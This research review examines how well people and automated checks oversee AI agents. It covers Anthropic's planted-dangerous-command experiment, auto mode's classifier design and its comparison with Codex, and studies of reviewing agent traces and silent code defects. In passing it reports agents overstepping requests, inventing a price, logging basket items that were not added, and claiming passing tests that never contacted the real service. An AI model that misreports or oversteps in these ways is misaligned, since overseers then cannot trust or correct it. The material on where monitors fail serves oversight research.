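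Anthropic's better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, so Claude Code users are willing to say no when there is something worth discussing. But a plan contains many choices, and users may reject one they mostly like in order to change one part. The rejection rate for plans also doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people approve. To measure that, researchers would have to show users commands already known to be dangerous.

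### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. If they did, nothing dangerous ran.

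The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows from those figures:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
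| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers and the check together would have caught 943 commands (about 89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers added so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the check. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If they had caught both groups at the same rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 allowed commands instead of six.

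The 89.6% figure assumes that people would behave the same way with an automated check as without one. They might read less carefully because they expected the check to catch problems, or more carefully if it handled the routine actions and left them only a few prompts a day. Anthropic didn't test either arrangement.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but so would a tendency for people who clicked through quickly to be the ones who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random.

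Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving commands in their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or not cared what happened to a test environment, and shorter sessions wouldn't help with any of these.

### How far the comparison reaches

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when agents run for longer. An outside vendor ran the sessions and Anthropic published the main counts. But its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether those commands were unusually easy for the check to recognise.

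The testers also risked little, because the code wasn't theirs. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People protecting their own work might well catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

A reviewer also has to let safe commands through, since blocking everything would catch every dangerous command. The experiment's results don't include a false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused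 the action, so attentive people do catch some of these actions in their own work.

These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't reverse the result for an average user, who would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the check. Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

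Anthropic's second comparison, of real sessions, provides much weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

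Users could still choose whether to use auto mode, and Anthropic advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure, so they may have kept Manual mode for work where serious damage was possible. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about six harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and seven with auto mode, so auto mode would look slightly worse. To settle this, Anthropic would need to publish the share of all sessions in each mode that ended in serious harm.

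An independent experiment found that people can do much better when they understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked to approve each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

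There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. This may explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The two percentages measure different things, though, because many of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested but not dangerous. For example, 88% of people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

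Another group had a model review the actions first and pass doubtful ones to the user. The model sent users all seven unrequested actions, and users blocked 53.9% of them, close to the result for people who reviewed every action themselves. An automated check that leaves the decision to a person is therefore only as strict as that person. Participants also reported feeling in control whichever system they used, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much a system protects them.

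### How auto mode decides

When Claude's auto mode blocks an action, it usually sends the problem back to the agent instead of asking the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. **The user's rules come first.** A rule can forbid an action, allow it or require a permission prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad rules that allow actions, such as one covering every Python command, because the check would otherwise never see some of the most dangerous commands.
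2. **Low-risk actions go ahead.** The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without a check, apart from some protected files. The first time it tries to read something outside that folder, Claude Code asks the user.
3. **A second model checks most other actions.** These include most commands and network requests. The model looks for actions that are destructive, reach outside the systems the user trusts, or go beyond the request.
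4. **The agent receives any refusal.** It gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. The user also gets a notification and can approve another attempt, but that attempt goes through the check again.
5. **Repeated refusals return control to the user.** After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. When the user approves the waiting action, auto mode resumes.

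If the food bank's manager asks the agent to "tidy up the donor records", the agent can edit its program in the project folder without any check. If it then tries to delete an old table from the live database, the check should block it, because the request was too vague to count as permission and the deletion may be permanent. The agent might make a backup copy and leave the table alone, or ask what to do. If the manager then tells it to delete that particular table, the check can treat this as permission.

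The check described in Anthropic's March article has two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model considers it again with more reasoning. In the March tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of real unwanted actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

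The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It might, for example, treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. These mistakes are about what the user meant to authorise, which only the user knows for certain.

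Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, also replaces the user with a reviewing model, but the agent runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives only requests to go beyond those limits.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes ahead without review | Most reading, edits in the working folder, and actions the user's narrower rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
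| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, standing instructions and most of the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's updates, and relevant actions and their results |
| When it stops after repeated refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens then | Permission prompts return | The turn ends |
| Whether the user can overrule a refusal | They can approve a retry, but the check may block it again | They can approve one retry, but the reviewer may refuse it again |

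Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

The sandbox sets a firm limit on most actions, so Auto-review has fewer chances to make a mistake. But Auto-review doesn't check actions that the sandbox allows, so an agent with permission to edit the donor list could fill it with errors without being stopped. Auto mode also doesn't check edits in the working folder. In both products, the user still has to check whether the work is right.

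### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as an optional research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API customers to follow. In March 2026, Anthropic presented it mainly as a safer choice for people who had turned off all permission prompts.

Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Anthropic said that people who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether to switch. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn auto mode on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

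Anthropic then extended the default to other products. In October, it turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science, wherever the mode was available. On 22 October, it announced that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Non-interactive runs still started in Manual mode, as did sessions in organisations using the settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

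In about three months, approving each action went from the default for most Claude Code users to an option they had to choose. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is much more convenient, but it also means a mistaken agent can continue for longer before anyone checks.

### What the user gives up

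In Manual mode, an action that needs approval doesn't happen until the user says yes, whereas in auto mode it happens unless a rule or the check stops it. So if the user is away from the computer, the action waits in Manual mode but can go ahead in auto mode.

The check also looks only for dangerous or unauthorised actions, whereas a user may refuse a safe action because the agent has misunderstood the task. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave misunderstandings as a reason for stepping in almost twice as often as risky commands. Permission prompts gave attentive users a chance to notice misunderstandings early, and auto mode removes many of those chances. Anthropic says auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so some planning decisions may move to the agent along with the approvals.

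Anthropic also decides much of what counts as acceptable. In March, its default rules blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone's work builds on. According to Anthropic's documentation, the current version allows this by default. Both policies may be reasonable, but a team that relied on the first one needs to know that it changed. Users can print the rules built into Claude Code, but Anthropic says the rules in force can differ from the printed ones when its servers carry out the check.

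In auto mode, users cannot override some refusals. Anthropic designed the check never to approve certain ways of sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks for it. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This protects people from their own hasty instructions, but the vendor's judgement overrides theirs within auto mode.

Users keep a good deal of authority over the overall arrangement. Unless their organisation has fixed the settings, they can return to Manual mode, forbid particular actions or require a prompt before them. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've checked it", and the check will enforce it. A limit stated this way is less reliable than a rule, because Claude Code shortens long conversations and may remove the message that set it.

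How much control a user loses by switching to auto mode depends on what they did before. Someone who approved every prompt without reading it could refuse actions but rarely did, so auto mode's check probably makes them safer while taking away little control. Someone who had switched off all prompts gains a safeguard. For someone who read every request carefully, Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression".

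Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that people depend on. This is good advice, but its own experiment shows that people can miss a dangerous command put in front of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding friction where the user most needs to stop and think. The food bank's manager could let auto mode handle routine work and require a prompt only before changes to the live donor database, with a plain description of what would change. That might produce two prompts a week instead of a hundred a day. People would probably read them more carefully, but neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's tested prompts that rare.

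## Do users catch mistakes in work the agent did on its own?

When users stop approving individual actions, they have to catch most of the agent's mistakes by reviewing the finished work. Some mistakes are obvious because a program crashes or a test fails. Others are silent defects, errors that no failed test or warning reveals, so users find them only by looking for them or when they cause trouble later.

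In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find silent defects in an agent's code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers set the agent's output in advance so that its code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect in two. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but were warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

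Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). That is much higher than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught at permission prompts, but these participants had several minutes for each task and knew that checking was part of it.

### How people missed a billing error

In one task, the agent had to work out how much each member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't affect it. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. A member with a £40 charge and a £40 refund should owe nothing, but the code would bill them £40.

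Many sensible checks can't reveal this error. For example, a test with a £40 charge and a cancelled £15 charge gives the right answer, because the code handles cancellations correctly. To find the error, the participant has to test a refund or read the line that handles refunds, and then realise the result is wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks with silent defects:

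| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect without a targeted check | 2 |

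The hardest part for participants was thinking of what might be wrong. In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Once participants had a result that exposed the defect, they usually fixed it (26 out of 35).

This may be why some defects were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed nine of 12 billing errors, but only one of 12 errors in a task about overlapping classes. In that task, the agent's code merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended, and people may not think to test that case. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

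Some participants asked the agent to check its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) suggests that this is weak protection. On average, the ten agents it examined missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions when checking their own work. They were usually right when they did report an error, but they repaired only about half of the errors they detected. At those average rates, if an agent gets 20 out of 100 tasks wrong, about one in ten of the solutions it passes as correct will be wrong.

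### Confidence, skill and experience

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed a defect. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed a defect and 4.30 when they fixed one.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. A manager might therefore learn more by asking people whether they checked a piece of work more carefully than usual, rather than whether they are confident in it.

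Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that longer checks alone would find more defects. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that measured attention by visible activity could therefore rate them as less attentive than participants who missed the defect.

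Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Experience with AI agents did not predict success at fixing these defects. This fits Anthropic's finding that knowledge of the subject helps people get good results from Claude Code.

### Does seeing a failure make people more careful?

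Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One said that finding out an article the AI cited did not exist "snapped me out of it".

The experiment gives some support to this idea. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people check more carefully, but that the effect fades after a single success.

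The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. A brief rise in alertness after a visible failure also does not fully explain the drop to 9%. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in the sequence, so they should have returned to about 40% when the effect wore off. The correct task may have made them less careful than they were at the start, or the low figure may be largely chance.

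Feedback on participants' own mistakes had a clearer effect. Halfway through, the researchers showed everyone how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, which more than 90% did in both halves, but they more often recognised the defect when they checked. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect that the tasks contained traps, which people rarely have reason to suspect in their everyday work.

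The experiment differs from ordinary work in other ways too. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and people might check less if defects were rarer. They might check more if the code were their own, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Each task involved only one function, whereas an agent working for hours can change dozens of files.

People also miss many errors outside programming. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, and only 55% even when it was off by four.

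### Why it is hard to judge work the agent did

Automation researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Endsley (1995), which has three parts: noticing what happened, understanding why it matters, and anticipating what may follow. In the billing task, a user would have to notice that the code skips refunds, understand that the totals are therefore too high, and anticipate that members will get the wrong bills.

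A programmer who writes the billing code by hand gets much of this awareness from doing the work. When the code has to handle a refund, they must decide what to do, and even if they decide wrongly, they know that there was a decision. A user who receives finished code from an agent is "out of the loop", as engineers put it, and may never realise that refunds needed separate treatment.

Lacking situation awareness is different from losing a skill. An excellent programmer can lack situation awareness of code that an agent wrote an hour ago. Studying the code can restore it, but that takes time, and the programmer may not know which parts to study.

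Users have more trouble catching mistakes as agents work for longer. *Atlas* describes a researcher who asks an agent to work out overnight why a way of prompting AI models works on some tests but not others. By morning the agent has read more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also reduced six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion. The researcher could ask the agent to explain the scoring rule, but would first have to find out that it matters.

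### Does watching the agent help?

Users might know more about what an agent did if they watch it work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 websites built for the study, each with a different manipulative trick, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data or a false claim that a product was about to sell out. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and, for the other eight, watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. They could pause a recording or skip it if they disagreed with what the agent was doing, and letting it play counted as approval.

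Averaged across the 16 tricks, the avoidance rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising the agent. Tang and colleagues' figures show better results with supervision in ten of the 16 tasks, no difference in four and worse results in two, although they say supervision helped in 14.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. People supervising it avoided those 11 about 98% of the time, but there was little left for them to catch. On the other five, they avoided the trick 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when working alone. Participants also often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected.

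Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention to what it was doing, an effect called attentional tunnelling. When participants were asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, 66% of answers were "no" if they had supervised the agent and 59% if they had worked alone. One participant said that the agent had clicked on one item on a product page and "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent made its choices, and someone who assumes that it picked the cheapest product has no reason to look for a cheaper one.

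Each trick appeared on only one website, and only about half of the participants supervised the agent on any given site. Newer agents may also behave differently from Operator. But the study suggests that people who watch an agent can learn a lot about the steps it took while learning little about the alternatives.

### What is wrong with action traces

Most agents provide an action trace, a record of their steps that may include explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can use these traces to find mistakes. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, or reviewed its work.

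In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could inspect the full trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them ended up with the right answer.

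Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else. It could also be wrong. In a food-ordering task, the trace recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two.

The second study compared three shorter summaries, with the full trace still available. A flowchart showed the steps the agent took. A written summary explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and what had to be true for the answer to be correct. Participants then decided whether the agent's answer was right.

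When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can lead to this mistake because a good plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried it out properly. The chart may show that the agent looked up the ticket prices and compared them with the cost of a pass, but not that it made up one of the prices.

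However, each summary came with different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Participants also took longer with the specification, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the other summaries.

### A better interface, but no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant part of the trace and the screenshots. A separate list showed the agent's assumptions, such as its choice of the most common breed for a question about dogs. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

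Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small difference arose because they rejected correct answers twice with the ordinary trace and never with the new interface.

Participants who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271. But the interface also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace.

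The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. The interface made the agent's claims easier to read but didn't check whether they were true. Someone who sees a column of ticks may feel that the work has already been independently reviewed.

The study was small, and its results are compatible with anything from a large improvement in accuracy to a moderate decline. Participants could also search the web, so some redid the task themselves. This probably made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in daily use, when few people would do that.

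### Showing the evidence instead of a summary

Another approach is to take users to the evidence. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found that in 96 recorded web tasks, only about three of the agent's 12 steps on average contained anything needed to check the answer. The system picks out the web pages that matter and opens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. If someone asked for the cheapest flat in Detroit and the agent searched in Highland Park, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on that page.

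Fourteen people used the system for half of their tasks and ordinary source links for the rest. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it slightly more often with the system, but the difference could have been due to chance. They reached a correct answer faster with it, in 130 seconds on average rather than 168, and found the work easier. The system also missed about one in seven of the pages people would need, and a missing page might be the one that reveals the error.

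*Atlas* displays an agent's long run as a tree whose branches show which options the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed work that agents had done for them over about 84 minutes, once with the tree and once with an ordinary chat window and file viewer. They found the agent's decisions much easier to understand with the tree, and all but one reported a lower workload. The ordinary version contained the same information about rejected options, but the researchers had trouble finding it in the long record.

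The *Atlas* study did not test whether people found mistakes. Some participants thought the tree made little difference when they judged whether the findings were sound or contradicted each other. Seeing that the agent ruled out an experiment helps a researcher ask whether it should have, but the researcher still has to know enough to answer.

### Using AI to find the choices that matter

Even a clear record can contain too many choices to check. Sun and colleagues tried to narrow them down with a second AI model. A program first sorts the record into groups that link each request or condition to what the agent did and the result. The second model then reads the agent's work, picks out decisions that the user should verify, and points to the evidence.

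The method was tried in five research tasks based on real problems. In one, Codex had to choose between several versions of a program that sorts examples into categories. One version got 90 out of 120 test examples right, compared with 86 for the original, so Codex chose it. But eight of that version's 80 extra training examples were altered copies of test examples, so it had in effect seen part of the test in advance. With the extra review, Codex noticed this, told the user, and kept the original.

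In another task, Codex reported that a connection to an outside service had passed its tests. The review found that the tests had used a saved response and never contacted the service. However, Sun and colleagues ran each task only once with the review and once without it, and they chose the tasks for having hidden problems like these.

Their larger tests of the method included 50 real coding sessions that contained a decision worth raising with the user and 50 that did not. With the method, the model GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group, up from 46% without it, and its false alarms in the second group fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group but also 84% of the second, so a user would learn very little from its warnings.

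False alarms matter more if most sessions contain nothing worth raising. Suppose five sessions in 100 contain something that is. At the rates for GLM-5.3, the user would get about three useful warnings and 15 unnecessary ones. After a few weeks, they might start to ignore the warnings, as people come to ignore permission prompts.

The models also had some of the same trouble as people. In roughly 70% to 80% of the cases they got wrong in the tests on code, they had already seen the relevant evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether people catch more mistakes when they receive the model's warnings.

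### Which aids improve detection?

Researchers have tried many other aids, including warnings and displays of the AI's reasoning. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that these often improve measures such as error detection, speed or how much people like them. These benefits don't always come together, as the studies that measured people's performance or opinions show:

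| Aid | Wrong work that people caught or corrected | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions linked to the trace (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 with the aid, 13 of 24 without | Confidence when accepting a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 |
| Live pages of evidence (Zhang and colleagues) | 19 of 28 with the aid, 17 of 28 without | Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 |
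| A tree of the agent's choices (*Atlas*) | Not measured | Understanding of the agent's decisions rose from 3.8 to 6.0 out of 7 |
| Results of the user's own earlier work (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 18 of 35 afterwards, 10 of 36 before | Confidence fell slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 |

The two interfaces that the researchers tested for accuracy made people faster and more confident but didn't clearly help them find more errors. People could use the time they save to check more work, but they may not if the same interface convinces them that they have already checked enough. Designers who only asked users whether the interfaces helped would probably have judged both a success.

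Showing people their own mistakes came with the largest improvement in detection, and it did not make them more confident. Because everyone received the feedback, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. An employer could isolate the effect of feedback by giving it to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted defects each half finds.

The most dependable aid was a check that failed when the code was wrong, because the user didn't have to suspect a mistake first, but someone has to think of the check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should tell users which requirements the existing checks don't cover. In the billing task, a note that no check covered refunds would have pointed participants to the test they needed, while seeing only passed checks would have given them another reason to stop looking. The researchers have not yet tested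 whether such notes work, and people might skim a long list of untested requirements.

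## When should an agent ask before it acts?

An agent can limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question, report a problem or seek approval. Unlike a permission prompt, which the product imposes, this kind of stop happens only if the agent recognises that it needs the user.

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic then had Claude identify the common reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

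| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude Code mostly stopped to get a decision from the user. In 59% of its stops, it asked the user to choose between approaches, clarify a vague request or approve an action, and in another 33% it asked for information or access. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing context, so Claude should probably have asked sooner in some cases.

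Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before starting work, may affect the figures.

Complex tasks also give an agent more chances to ask because they take more actions. Suppose an agent asks a question after 2% of its actions, chosen at random. It will ask at least once in 18% of tasks that take ten actions and in 40% of tasks that take 25, even though its questions are unrelated to how uncertain it is.

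Usage records also leave out the questions an agent should have asked. If an agent guesses what a vague request means and carries on, the record shows no stop. To judge whether an agent asks at the right moments, researchers need to know what information a task lacks and how serious a wrong guess would be.

### Weighing a question against a guess

A simple rule is that an agent should ask when:

chance of choosing wrongly × resulting loss > cost of interrupting the user

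Suppose a community theatre asks an agent to order programmes for its next play. The agent finds two cast lists and is 95% sure which one is final. Reprinting the programmes would cost $200, and answering a question would take about $2 worth of the producer's time. The expected cost of guessing is 5% × $200 = $10, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask.

If the printer instead lets customers correct an order for $10 until six that evening, the expected cost of guessing falls to 5% × $10 = $0.50, so the agent should place the order and tell the producer which list it used. The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but it should ask only in the first. If an interruption costs $2, the agent should ask when the chance of a $200 error is above 1%, or when the chance of a $10 error is above 20%.

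However, the error costs $10 only if someone notices it before six. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. If the producer were as likely to catch the wrong cast list, a wrong guess would cost about $126 on average (39% × $10 + 61% × $200). Guessing would then cost about $6.30 on average, so the agent should ask after all. Guessing would be cheaper only if the producer caught at least 84% of such errors.

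The idea behind the rule is older than today's agents. In work on mixed-initiative interfaces, where people and software share control, Horvitz argued that an automated agent should weigh the expected downsides of acting against the downsides of deferring to the user, as *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) notes.

An agent can often make asking less disruptive and a wrong guess less harmful. It could put three questions in one message, or work on the layout while it waits for an answer about the cast. It could also prepare the order but leave it unsent, so that a wrong guess has no effect until someone approves the order.

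### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the agent doesn't notice that there are two cast lists, it will put the chance of a mistake near zero and won't ask, however serious the mistake would be. The rule doesn't help when the agent is confident and wrong, which is when asking matters most.

In an experiment in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates its uncertainty about each request from 0 to 1 before acting. A score of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they did not state, so the agent would be guessing. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask. Scoring makes the agent look for missing information, but a single threshold ignores how much the user would lose from a wrong guess. The agent would ask as readily about the colour of the programme as about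 a payment.

The rule also includes only the losses that someone thinks to count. The $200 covers reprinting, but not the disappointment of an actor whose name is missing on opening night. The agent may know little about the actor, and asking the producer won't necessarily protect the actor, because a producer in a hurry may not check the names. When a mistake would mainly hurt someone other than the user, the agent may need to ask that person, or the theatre may need to have the cast approve the list.

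Some decisions belong to the user even if the agent can predict them. Suppose the agent is 95% sure which of two covers the director would choose, and both cost the same. A wrong guess would do almost no financial harm, so under the rule the agent should pick one. But the director may want to choose, and loses that choice even if the agent guesses correctly. This matters more for questions of value. For example, if some of the theatre's members object to a company that wants to advertise with it, the members should vote on whether to accept the advertisement, even if the agent can predict the result.

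Finally, the rule treats each question separately, although a user who gets many questions may pay less attention to each. A question prevents a mistake only if the user reads it and answers correctly, so its benefit falls as attention does. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their permission prompts. If the producer were no more attentive, asking about the cast list would save $1.36 on average and cost $2. The producer would probably do better, because choosing between two lists takes more thought than clicking "allow".

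An agent can ask less often by choosing its questions better. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its questions by measuring what it is uncertain about. Compared with other methods, the agent achieved 7–39% higher coverage on ambiguous tasks and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

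Both companies publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how past conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Such context can save the user a question. For example, the theatre's last order may show which paper it likes, though relying on that order can mislead the agent if the theatre has since changed its mind.

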